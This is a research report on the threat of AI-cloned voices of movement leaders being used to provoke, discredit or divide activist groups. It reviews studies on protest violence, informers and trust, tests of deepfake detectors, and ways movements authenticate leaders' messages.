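None of the experiments described here played activists an instruction in the cloned voice of their own leader. It is hard to say whether the results therefore overstate or understate how well activists would detect such a fake. Laboratory participants are often on the lookout for fakes, which should make them better at spotting them than someone checking a phone on the way to a picket line. But participants cannot ask a friend about the message or notice that it came from an unfamiliar number.

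A useful experiment would need a leader who consents to the cloning and members who agree in advance to a security exercise at an unannounced time. Researchers would send the members a harmless instruction, perhaps to bring a yellow folder to the next meeting. They would randomly assign each branch to receive it as text, as a genuine recording or as a clone, and either from the leader's usual account or from an unknown number. They would then count how many members brought the folder, how many checked with the leader and how many warned the others, and afterwards tell everyone what had happened.

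This would test whether likeness or access matters more in AI impersonation. A perfect clone from an unknown number should be more convincing than plain text from the leader's own account if likeness matters more, and less convincing if access does.

The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose 40% of members follow the text and 60% follow the clone. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

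$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

people in each condition if everybody decided independently. Members of a branch talk to each other, so their decisions will be similar. With branches of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between members, the number needed roughly doubles, to about 184. Ten branches per condition would be enough, or 60 branches and 1,200 people for all six conditions. A large union could manage that.

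The weak point is that the request is so mild. Someone who brings a folder because a familiar voice asked might still refuse to bring a brick. Researchers cannot ethically ask people to bring bricks, but they could add a request that members would mildly dislike, such as leaving their union badges at home, and measure how much of the familiar voice's advantage remains.

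## Studies of what violence and infiltration do to movements

Researchers can judge the likely effects of a successful provocation from studies of how real leaders' words affect support for violence, how the public reacts to violent protest, and how informers affect trust. The strongest evidence is that people usually think less of a group after learning that it has been violent. The evidence on whether a message can make followers violent is much weaker.

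### Leaders' words

Most of the experiments test messages against violence. In 2019 and 2020 Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason showed some Americans a quotation in which Donald Trump or Joe Biden condemned violence, showed others nothing, and asked both groups about political violence. Mason, Kalmoe and colleagues (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, written for the congressional committee on the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, report that the quotations lowered support for violence by 3 points from 10 in the first survey and by 6 points from 18 in the second. In 2021 a statement by Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, lowered support by 2.5 points, and one by the Fox News presenter Sean Hannity lowered it by 2.

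Trump's message against violence worked about as well on Democrats as on Republicans, and Biden's worked about as well on Republicans as on Democrats. If the effect depended on trust in the speaker, people should have responded more to their own side's leader. Perhaps any reminder that violence is wrong would have had the same effect, but Kalmoe and Mason did not test an anonymous one. The result is slight evidence against the idea that impersonating a leader gives a provocateur much influence. A leader's authority might still matter more in a call for violence, because people hardly need a leader to tell them that violence is wrong but might well need one to convince them to make an exception.

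Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu's *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* was a much larger experiment and found smaller effects. It tested 25 messages and exercises on 32,059 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support for partisan violence was 10.8 among people who saw none of them. An article quoting a leader of the reader's own party against violence lowered support by 1.56 points. The article also told readers that more than 90% of their party's supporters rejected violence, so the leader's words may explain only part of the drop. An advertisement in which rival candidates for governor of Utah promised to respect the election result lowered support by 2.00 points. About two weeks later, the effects on support for violence were roughly half their original size, though a provocateur may need an effect to last only one evening.

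Fewer experiments test words that push people towards violence. In 2014 Kalmoe compared political messages that used mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, with neutral versions. The metaphors raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities and had little effect on others. *A populist incitement* (2026) tested attacks by populist politicians in Argentina, Czechia, Germany and Italy. Uncivil attacks were associated with a marginal rise in support for violence among the politicians' followers, especially for severe acts such as shooting opponents. Neither study tested direct orders, so they probably understate the effect an order could have on someone already inclined to obey it, but they give no reason to expect that most followers would obey.

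One of the 25 treatments in the American megastudy backfired. It was a video, meant as a warning, that showed unrest and repression in countries where democracy had collapsed and ended with scenes from the Capitol attack. It raised support for partisan violence by 2.29 points, mainly because of its effect on the most conservative Republicans. The video moved opinion at least as far as the leaders' statements did, but in the opposite direction.

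All of these figures measure what people say in surveys, and people mean different things by "violence". Some of Kalmoe and Mason's respondents were thinking of fistfights and others of widespread killing. Answers also depend on the target. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* describes research in which people seemed readier to endorse violence against the person they considered most harmful to America than against the other party's leaders in general.

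Some evidence comes from the Capitol riot. Mason and colleagues note that after Trump finally called on his supporters to leave, videos show rioters telling others to go and citing his statement as the reason. Police were clearing the building at the time, so nobody can say how many would have left anyway. But the rioters heard about the statement from others in the crowd whom they had no reason to suspect, and a forged statement could spread in the same way.

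Violent acts can also raise or lower support for violence. *The July 2024 Trump assassination attempt was followed by lower in-group support* (2024) found that support for partisan violence fell among Republicans after a gunman shot at their candidate. The fall did not last, according to PsyPost's *Trump assassination attempt lowered Republican support for violence and boosted party unity*. By contrast, Dolan (2026), in *The "folk hero" narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats' support for violence*, reports a study in which Democrats' support for violence against Republicans rose after police arrested Mangione over the killing of a health insurance executive. This may be because Republicans identified with the victim, while some Democrats admired the suspect. If so, a provocation that ends with a sympathetic victim might make a movement less supportive of violence.

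### What a riot costs

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on protest tactics. Participants read about campaigners for causes such as animal rights or banning abortion, who either protested moderately or did something more extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The extreme actions lowered support for the movement and, in five of the six experiments, also for the cause. The later experiments traced the effect through several steps: participants considered the action immoral, felt less emotional connection to the activists, stopped identifying with them and so supported them less.

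The researchers also noted that a few dissidents can incite others to extreme action even when the movement has planned none, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). This resembles what an agent provocateur does, except that the dissidents are sincere.

An opponent can gain directly from a movement's violence. In an earlier experiment, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg gave 800 people accounts of clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* reports that violence by the anti-racists could reduce support for them and increase support for the white nationalists. The white nationalists' violence did them little harm, because people already expected it. A provocateur can therefore do the most harm to movements with a peaceful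 reputation.

Experiments of this kind often use invented groups, so participants withdraw their support over violence that never took place. A believable false report might therefore reduce support for a real movement too. However, the participants had never heard of these groups, and no spokesperson denied the story.

Evidence from real riots is harder to interpret, but it mostly supports the same conclusion. In May 2016 police in Barcelona evicted a squat from a former bank, and several nights of rioting followed. The squat had links to 15M, a large and previously nonviolent movement against austerity. *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) uses a door-to-door survey of 1,500 residents that happened to be under way at the time. Among those who gave an opinion, sympathy with 15M fell from 65% before the riots to 55% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between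 the people interviewed before and after, Muñoz and Anduiza estimate the fall at 12 percentage points.

Support fell by about 7 points among people who had voted for parties close to the movement, and by 13 to 16 among everyone else. A riot may therefore do little to trouble the activists themselves while alienating the people they hoped to win over. Loyal supporters may not always react so mildly, however. *The push of political violence* found that exposure to violent protests by Trump's Make America Great Again movement reduced support among its staunchest supporters.

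Muñoz and Anduiza acknowledge that their Barcelona study can't attribute the 12-point fall in support to the riots alone, because the eviction, the police response and the politicians' comments came at the same time. The effect also took several days to appear, and the survey ended too soon to show whether support recovered. But attitudes to unrelated movements did not change in a similar way, so a general souring of the public mood is an unlikely explanation.

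Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares voting in American counties that were near Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 with voting in counties that were not. According to PoliSciData's summary, nonviolent protest was associated with a rise of 1.6% to 2.5% in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties, while violence by protesters probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968 and may have decided that election.

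Riots do not break out at random, and places that had them may have been changing politically for other reasons. To get around this, Wasow used rainfall. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, rain kept people indoors in some places, which therefore had fewer riots. Since rain falls regardless of local politics, the difference in later voting between wet and dry counties should reflect the riots. This works only if that week's rain had no other connection with how people voted in November, which one can make plausible but not prove. The estimate is also imprecise, since a shift of 1.5% and one of 7.9% would have very different political consequences.

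Wasow found that news coverage tended to favour civil rights when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, but shifted to crime and social control when protesters started the violence. A provocateur who breaks the first window can therefore turn the next day's coverage towards crime, even if the police respond more violently than any protester did.

The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. In a 2019 study with Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, Enos found a different result, with support for spending on public schools rising in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. Voters there had just seen a jury acquit police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, so many may have connected the riot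 with an injustice.

Violence can also split public opinion. *Interpreting Unrest* used surveys from four American cities before and after the 1967 riots, and found that the violence widened the gap between Black and white residents' views on whether the rioters had legitimate grievances and whether the unrest would help. A citywide average would have hidden much of this divergence.

### When extremists help moderates

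Some researchers argue that a radical flank can benefit the rest of a movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. The experiments described one group of campaigners, then a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or used radical tactics. In the climate version, the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

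Average support for the moderates was 73.2 after people had read about the stone-throwers, compared with 69.3 after they had read about another peaceful group. Participants considered the moderates less radical by contrast, identified with them more and so supported them more. The radicals' tactics produced this effect, while more extreme demands made little difference.

In the animal rights version, the moderates gained 0.24 points on the researchers' scale, while radical tactics lowered the score of the group that used them by 0.95, about four times as much. The moderates' gain depends on people seeing two separate groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that it could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the factions are one.

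A forged order to commit violence would make a moderate leader look like a radical. If a fake recording has the head of a peaceful climate group telling members to throw stones, the group would no longer look reasonable next to radicals. The research on radical flanks therefore gives the impersonated group little reason for reassurance, though a rival group might benefit by looking better in comparison.

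*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two similar experiments. In Britain, a radical flank raised support for the moderates in a campaign about university catering. In the United States, the radical flank of an anti-fracking movement mainly lowered support for the radicals. Participants read about the moderates and the radicals one after the other, which makes a contrast more likely than it would be in ordinary life. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) sets out a plan to repeat the American experiment.

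Real news coverage and reader comments suggest that disruptive protest can help moderate activists with one audience and hurt them with another. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future, which organises authorised marches, and Last Generation, whose members blocked roads. They checked samples of the model's classifications against those of human readers. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future itself would have predicted. So did comments on left-leaning sites, while comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. The benefit disappeared over longer periods, and people who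 comment on news articles are hardly typical of the public.

Chenoweth and Schock studied mass nonviolent movements with major aims, such as bringing down a government, and compared those that had an armed wing or armed allies with those that did not. They concluded that such movements often succeed despite the violence but seldom because of it. A weakness of this kind of comparison is that a movement may turn to violence because it is already losing.

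### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different outcomes. A riot can make people dislike the rioters, think better of a separate moderate group and still want the government to address the grievance. *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest* (2025) found that violent protests brought disapproval but also a policy response, whatever the protesters' race. In *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, Black Lives Matter protesters worried that riots would damage the movement's image but thought them necessary to get attention. A provocateur would find it easier to persuade someone to riot if they already held that view.

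The main objection to the laboratory results is that they don't account for differences in attention. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that experimenters make every participant read about the protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about an extreme protest than a polite one. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 4% of them, while a disruptive protest reaches a million and wins over 1%. The march gains 4,000 supporters and the disruption 10,000. But the extra attention only helps if the disruption wins over more people than it puts off. If it has a net loss of 1% instead, reaching a million people rather than 100,000 increases the loss from 1,000 supporters to 10,000. The Barcelona figures suggest that a riot can easily put off more people than it wins over.

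Novelty may matter as well. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies capture people's first irritation with an unfamiliar group, and that this irritation may fade as people get used to the group. A provocation that produces one shocking night would be more like the situation in those studies than like years of familiar roadblocks.

The effect of violence also depends on what people think of the authorities. PsyPost's *Study on protesting finds non-violence better communicates the illegitimacy of a situation* describes an experiment with Australians in which violent protest was generally less persuasive than nonviolent protest. The pattern changed when the authorities were known to be corrupt, and peaceful protest then made people more willing to support extreme methods. Results from Barcelona may therefore be a poor guide to places like Indonesia in 2025, where many people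 already despised the politicians whose houses the crowds looted.

These disagreements are mostly about whether others in the movement, or its cause, might benefit. There is far less dispute that the group blamed for the violence usually loses support. That group also cannot rely on sympathisers to excuse the violence. In two experiments in *When Push Comes to Shove* (Phillips, 2025), Americans judging acts of political violence gave much more weight to the target and severity of the attack than to the attacker's party or other characteristics.

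Lost popularity can also have legal consequences. British politicians cited the roadblocks and other stunts of the climate group Just Stop Oil when they argued for stronger police powers, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. But a poll taken before the group became known found 63% support for criminalising tactics such as blocking roads. The protests may have given the government a convenient example more than they changed people's minds. A convincing fake could also provide such an example.

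### Informers and trust

The most detailed study of repression and suspicion inside a single movement is Christian Davenport's *How Social Movements Die* (2015). It covers the Republic of New Africa, a group founded in Detroit in 1968 to seek an independent Black nation in the American South. Davenport used police and FBI files from 1968 to 1973, including informants' reports on meetings, to trace what the authorities did, what members discussed afterwards and how the organisation changed.

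Davenport argues that repression and internal quarrels destroyed the group together, each making the other worse. Members expected the government to attack openly and tried to prepare for it. In March 1969 police did storm one of their meetings in a Detroit church, arresting more than 140 people, after someone shot an officer dead outside. Guards and drills are some use against a raid but do little to ease the suspicion that one of the guards may be an informer. As trust declined, ordinary disagreements about strategy became harder to settle.

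The method is limited because it covers only one organisation, and much of the record comes from people paid to spy on it. A group that was already falling apart might also have produced more rumours about informers, which would make suspicion a symptom of the decline as well as a cause. The same doubt applies to the split between Newton and Cleaver.

A study of East Germany handles that problem better, although it concerns a whole society rather than a movement. The Stasi, the communist secret police, had almost 190,000 unofficial informers in 1989. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied whether places with more informers were less trusting after the regime fell. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. The researchers instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi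 district borders. These counties could be similar in other respects but have quite different numbers of informers, because the district offices recruited at different rates.

The researchers found that more spying led to lower trust in other people and in institutions, and that the difference persisted long after reunification. Incomes and self-employment were also lower, and unemployment was higher. The comparison assumes that districts did not differ in other ways that matter, such as how local officials ran schools or factories. The researchers could test for some of these differences, but probably not all.

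Findings about the Stasi also may not apply to forged messages. East Germans lived with real informers for decades, and after 1991 many read their own files and learned which friend or colleague had reported on them. Members of a group chat that receives one fake screenshot have experienced much less. But East Germans could at least find out who had betrayed them, while a group that suspects an innocent member because of a forgery has no file that would clear that person.

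Simple arithmetic shows why one rumour can do so much. Suppose a group of 20 comes to believe that exactly one member is an informer. An innocent member who has no idea which one, and who needs five others for a task, will estimate the chance of picking the informer as

$$\frac{5}{19} \approx 0.26.$$

Many people would not take a one in four chance of arrest. The calculation is the same if the rumour is false but people believe it. Members can respond by working only with close friends, but then newcomers have nothing to do and the group stops growing. Amory Starr and colleagues interviewed activists for a 2008 study of surveillance in the United States. The activists described such changes, including wariness of new people and reluctance to keep notes.

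An impersonator might aim to discredit a movement, divide it or radicalise it. The research best supports the first, since evidence from both experiments and a real riot shows that a group loses support when the public blames it for violence. Division may do deeper and longer-lasting harm, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from a few historical cases involving real spies, and no experiment has randomly assigned activist groups to hear a false rumour or none. The evidence is weakest for radicalisation, since messages from leaders have moved average attitudes by only a few points and the studies did not test direct orders.

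This ranking reflects how well researchers have established each effect, not how much damage it could do. A single follower who obeys a forged order could injure someone.

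## Tests of deepfake detection tools

Detection software may not settle whether a suspicious voice note sent to a strike committee is fake. The best commercial tools now make very few mistakes on clean English speech, but they are less reliable on the kind of recordings activists pass around. When fakes are rare, even a fairly accurate tool raises mostly false alarms.

### How detectors and analysts work

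Most detectors are classifiers, which developers train on clips known to be genuine and clips known to be AI-made. The model learns statistical differences between the two, such as patterns in the sound's frequencies, that people may be unable to hear. It then scores each new clip, and the tool labels the clip fake if the score is above a set threshold. For video, the model may score a few dozen frames and average the results.

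A false positive is a genuine clip that the tool labels fake, and a false negative is a fake that it labels genuine. Raising the threshold for labeling a clip fake reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the tool's scores separate fakes from genuine clips across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged, and the AUC equals the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

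The threshold matters a lot in practice. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools on 173 political videos from social media, 141 of them fake. The published rates imply that Hive Moderation missed 93 of the fakes but wrongly flagged only three of the 32 genuine videos. Another tool, AI or Not, missed 24 fakes but wrongly flagged 19 genuine videos.

Deepfake detectors look for signs of AI, so they could miss a human impersonator. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a leaked call in which a Georgian cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, seemed to withdraw his support for protests. Fact-checkers wanted to know both whether AI had made the recording and whether the speaker was really Yurashvili.

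Speaker comparison addresses the second question by measuring the disputed voice against authentic samples. A good clone will also match those samples closely, so analysts may have to look for finer differences. In a Bolivian case, one team cloned the voice of the businessman Marcelo Claure and compared its fake with the disputed recording. The method needs enough genuine speech. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that it was no use for a local journalist in Venezuela who had little or no public audio. Many union branch secretaries would have the same problem unless their members had kept recordings.

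Human analysts also search for the original by looking up quotations, running reverse image searches and comparing a clip with full-length footage of the same event. They check whether the lip movements match the sounds and whether the setting makes sense. Knowing the language helps. A Spanish linguist's analysis of rhythm and grammar helped confirm that a disputed recording of Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, was authentic. The Ukrainian fact-checkers StopFake played a supposed recording of Joe Biden to native speakers of American English, who noticed a wrong vowel in "patriot", according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

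### Fakes found in circulation

For years, developers mostly tested detectors on fakes made in laboratories. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses suspicious material that people flagged on social media or submitted to a checking site during 2024. It includes 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, in 52 languages.

Three open-source audio detectors that had achieved AUCs of 0.99 or more on their original test data fell to between 0.43 and 0.58 on different data. Three video detectors fell from between 0.87 and 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.63. These scores made the detectors almost useless. The December 2024 versions of the best commercial products correctly classified 89% of the audio and 78% of the video.

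Even those figures may overstate how well the detectors work. Chandra and colleagues left out clips that their own analysts could not classify, which are the ones people most need help with. When other evidence ran out, they also required two commercial detectors to agree before labelling audio fake, which favours commercial detectors. They based their estimate that human analysts should be at least 90% accurate on how often their labellers agreed, but two labellers can make the same mistake.

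When Lin and colleagues tested newer commercial tools in September 2025, Reality Defender classified 93.5% of political images correctly, but no commercial tool exceeded 77.3% on videos. Because 81.5% of the videos were fake, calling every video fake would have scored higher, so AUC is more informative than accuracy here. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest video AUC, at 0.85. However, some paid models can search the web and may have found published fact-checks of famous fakes, which wouldn't exist for a new clip in a private chat.

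### The newest audio and video results

Audio detectors improved quickly in 2026, at least on clean recordings. The speech-testing company Podonos keeps a set of 4,524 English clips, half of them genuine, and does not reveal which. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that two of the firm's models made only three mistakes each in the October release. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh work for Neural Defend, but Podonos did the scoring. Thirteen of the 28 systems reached 95% accuracy, compared with two of eight in May.

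Most of the models that anyone can download performed close to chance, but one, pellav2, reached 95.8%. Activists could run it on their own computers instead of uploading sensitive recordings to a company.

Results also improved on a broader set of tests. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard that combines 14 datasets. On that leaderboard, *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports an equal error rate of about 1.5%, which is the rate of both false positives and false negatives when the detection threshold is set to make the two rates equal.

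Scores like these may overstate how well a tool copes with unfamiliar recordings. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) audited 39 collections of fake speech for *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* and found that many drew their genuine speech from the same sources. A detector may therefore score well partly because it was trained on similar recordings. Podonos also takes its genuine clips from well-known public collections, which do not sound much like a voice note recorded on a picket line. Podonos has made telephone-quality versions of the test, but the October release included no results for them.

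A detection tool that is accurate in one medium can be inaccurate in another. Reality Defender, the most accurate commercial tool on Lin's images, wrongly flagged as fake 53.7% of the genuine speech it accepted for analysis in the Podonos test.

The latest video results are much worse. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine academic detectors on 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking, made by seven recent AI systems, and 271 real ones. The detectors had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of 0.70, and several were close to 0.5. One of them had scored 0.94 on an earlier benchmark.

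Outdated training data seems to cause much of the problem. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator, its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, which it had not trained on. But retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered its average AUC. The test clips were silent, so detectors could not check whether lips and speech matched. The researchers did not test commercial tools. Software can still catch fakes that people miss. The generator that fooled human viewers most often was among the easier ones for some detectors.

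### Why activists' recordings are harder

Activists seldom have a clean copy of a suspect recording. Messaging apps compress voice notes, and someone may then play the note aloud and record it on another phone. Each copy can lose some of the traces that a detector needs. The experts who examined the Morales recording received this kind of copy.

Short clips contain less evidence, and some tools reject them. In the Podonos test, Reality Defender rejected every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, about the time it takes to say "Go to the bridge now".

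Background noise, which is common at marches, also makes detection less accurate. Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained audio detectors on part of their own collection, accuracy was about 8% lower on recordings with background noise, and lower still on those with music. Detectors also gave no clear result on a suspected walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, because radio speech differs from the speech in their training data. A false order on the marshals' radio might be hard to assess for the same reason.

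Accuracy was also about 7% lower on non-English speech. According to *AUDDT* (2025), only two of the speech datasets it reviewed explicitly cover different accents. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that arranges expert analysis, has had this problem with Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish. Human experts who don't know the language cannot catch the tool's mistakes.

Partly edited recordings are confusing to assess because detectors give a single verdict for the whole file. They may miss one synthetic sentence in a long genuine speech, and they can flag a harmless edit. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that had served as evidence against protesters. Experts found that the detector had reacted to blurring and to a red circle drawn to mark a detail. A defence lawyer who relied on the tool alone might have wrongly accused the prosecution of using a deepfake.

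Detectors can just as easily miss a fake. A recording spliced together from genuine passages, as the Wałęsa tape may have been, contains no synthetic speech to detect. Many video detectors examine only faces, so they are little help with footage like the fake explosion at Evin Prison.

Nobody has published a recent large test on the recordings most relevant to this report. *RADAR Challenge 2026* describes a competition using compressed, noisy and multilingual audio, whose results should be a better guide to how detection tools perform on them than tests on clean English audio.

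### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose volunteers run 10,000 clips through a detector, and 1% of the clips are fake. The tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. It will catch 90 of the 100 fakes, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 0.15.$$

An alarm from the same tool would be much more likely to be correct if the volunteers used it on a single clip they already distrusted. An alarm multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by $0.90 / 0.05 = 18$. If the odds were 1 to 99 beforehand, they become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. If the odds were even, they become 18 to 1, or about 95%. The table shows how much the probability after an alarm depends on what the volunteers had reason to believe before they used the tool.

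| Chance of a fake before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 82% | 3% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 99% | 30% |

The starting estimate of the chance that a message is fake should be high if it comes from an unknown number and contradicts everything the leader has said, and low if it is a routine reminder from the leader's usual account. Suspicion alone is a poor guide, though. About one-third of the cases people send to WITNESS turn out to be authentic material that someone had wrongly called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026).

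Poor audio makes both a flag and a pass weaker evidence. Suppose that on a noisy copy the tool detects only 60% of fakes and flags 30% of genuine clips. If a clip was equally likely to be fake or genuine before the test, a flag would raise the chance that it is fake only to 67%, and a pass would lower it only to 36%. A vendor's advertised accuracy does not reflect this loss if the vendor measured it on clean files.

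### Expert help from WITNESS

WITNESS set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. By 2024 it had about 40 experts in 15 teams, with specialities in video, images, audio and local context. They mostly help fact-checkers and local journalists who lack good tools, and are less likely to take requests from large newspapers. Human rights groups have also submitted material. A small movement can probably best reach the Force through a local fact-checker who already works with it. WITNESS also announced in its *Reality Check* a regional version in Brazil for the 2026 election.

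The Force has limited capacity. WITNESS promises "timely and in-depth analysis" in *Our Work on AI* but does not say how many hours it takes, so a movement may not get an answer before a march the same day.

Detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases that the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force handled in its first two years, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. Almost two-thirds of all cases were audio. In 33% of cases, the Force's experts used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts, which presumably settled some of the cases that the tools could not. The Force tends to receive difficult material, so the rate of unreliable results for ordinary clips is probably lower.

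This experience led WITNESS to publish TRIED, a benchmark for judging whether a detector is useful. It is a checklist and does not produce a score. Developers should ask whether a tool works on the files people really share, whether it explains its results and limits, and whether the intended users can afford and operate it. The list also covers fair performance across languages and skin tones, regular updates, and how well the tool works alongside other ways of checking files.

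A case from Mexico shows why explanations matter. Journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that flagged the original as fake. A percentage alone would not have shown them which result to trust. The Force used better tools to establish that the suspect image had been manipulated.

### With only hours to respond

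Members who receive a voice note telling them to attack a police line can decide to wait without running it through a detector. Checking through a second channel, such as by calling the leader's known number, is quicker and more useful. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) likewise describes detectors as insufficient on their own for high-risk decisions. "No AI found" should never be treated as permission to act, since the recording could be of a human mimic or an old speech.

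Detection is more useful for persuading outsiders. A leader's denial proves little by itself, but if a tool that performs well on similar recordings flags a recording as fake, journalists have some independent evidence. Sometimes a tool can also help trace a fake. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs offers a classifier for audio made with its own software, which correctly linked a 2024 robocall imitating Biden to the company's tools.

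The committee can keep the original file, note how it arrived and contact a fact-checker straight away, even if the analysis will come too late for the first decision. Before uploading anything, members should check who will be able to see it. The terms of the site that Chandra and colleagues used included the warning "Anything you share will not be private". Announcing that a recording is fake because one tool flagged it would also be unwise, since an opponent may find another tool that gives a different result.

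A false alarm can be as dangerous as a missed fake. A leader might send a hurried voice note from a noisy street, telling marchers to turn back because armed men are waiting ahead. If a detector wrongly flags the note as fake and the marchers trust the detector, they will keep walking toward the armed men.

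## How movements can authenticate their leaders' messages

Authenticating a message means establishing who sent it, which is separate from determining whether AI made the recording. Movements can do this with anything from a phone call to cryptography. Most of these methods are sound in principle, but they fail if someone has stolen the leader's account or members don't check.

### Code words in Northern Ireland

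The Provisional IRA, which used violence to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland, often phoned in warnings of its bombs. Many pranksters phoned in false warnings, so in the early 1970s IRA callers began giving code words to show that they were genuine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRA Code Words Spell Real Threat*.

The IRA chose these code words itself, and outsiders came to trust a word after bombs went off where callers using it had said they would. When too many people knew a word, the IRA replaced it. Hamill's *The Code Word Conundrum in the Northern Ireland Conflict* found no evidence that the IRA agreed the words with newsrooms or the police.

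A code word helped identify the caller, but the warning could still be false. A senior police officer said that callers had used one code word 61 times. There were bombs on 24 of those occasions, and the other 37 calls were hoaxes by genuine IRA callers, who could stop the trains without planting a bomb. Code words also leaked. Hamill cites a police investigation which found that London Underground employees had incited others to make bomb threats using code words their office had received. People who answered the phone often didn't know the code words. Staff at the television station UTV had no list of them when they took a warning half an hour before the Omagh bomb of 1998, which killed 29 people.

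Police officers told Hamill that they judged a code word together with the caller's accent, the rest of the message and any intelligence about planned attacks. Journalists could also rely on a recognised spokesman. In February 1996 a man phoned RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, shortly after 5.30 p.m. to announce the end of the IRA's ceasefire. He gave a recognised code name and code word, but RTÉ was not satisfied and did not include the statement at the start of its six o'clock news. The Irish Times' *IRA call for Charlie Bird signalled end of ceasefire* reports that the man then reached Charlie Bird, an RTÉ correspondent who knew him as a reliable source. RTÉ broadcast the statement at 6.58, and three minutes later a bomb exploded at Canary Wharf in London.

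RTÉ was right to want more than a code word, but getting further confirmation took almost an hour and a half. Hamill writes that the journalist recognised the caller's voice. Recognising a voice was good evidence in 1996, but it is much weaker now that software can clone one.

### Speaking as Anonymous

Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers and activists, has no leaders or membership list, so anybody can speak in its name. In August 2011 someone announced in a video that Anonymous would destroy Facebook on 5 November. Other accounts using the name replied that some participants were organising this but others disagreed. Nobody could show that the video was a forgery, because nobody had the authority to say what Anonymous was planning.

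This arrangement makes it hard to destroy the group by arresting its leaders, but it also lets an opponent issue a call to action without impersonating anyone. Participants can judge the call only on its merits.

Movements that do have leaders can borrow part of this approach. A nonviolent movement can announce that no call to violence is valid, whoever seems to have made it, so members can reject such a call without authenticating it. The rule also covers real leaders who work for the police. Yevno Azef's orders to the Socialist Revolutionaries' assassins would have passed any identity check, because they came from Azef himself. The rule doesn't help with an order that sounds harmless, such as a change of route that leads marchers into a police cordon.

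### Calling back

A strike captain who gets a voice note from the union's president can check it through a second channel by ringing the president's usual number. Confirmation shows that whoever controls that number stands by the message. The check works only if an opponent does not control both channels, and someone who has stolen the president's phone may control both. It is better to call someone who is standing next to the president. The recipient must also be the one who places the call, since an impersonator can easily call to confirm a fake message.

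An agreed phrase adds evidence that the caller knows a shared secret. It is best to choose the phrase in person, before any trouble starts. A fixed phrase is useless once an eavesdropper has heard it, so a short paper list of single-use words is safer. Such a list can work for a committee of five, but it would not stay secret in a union of five thousand.

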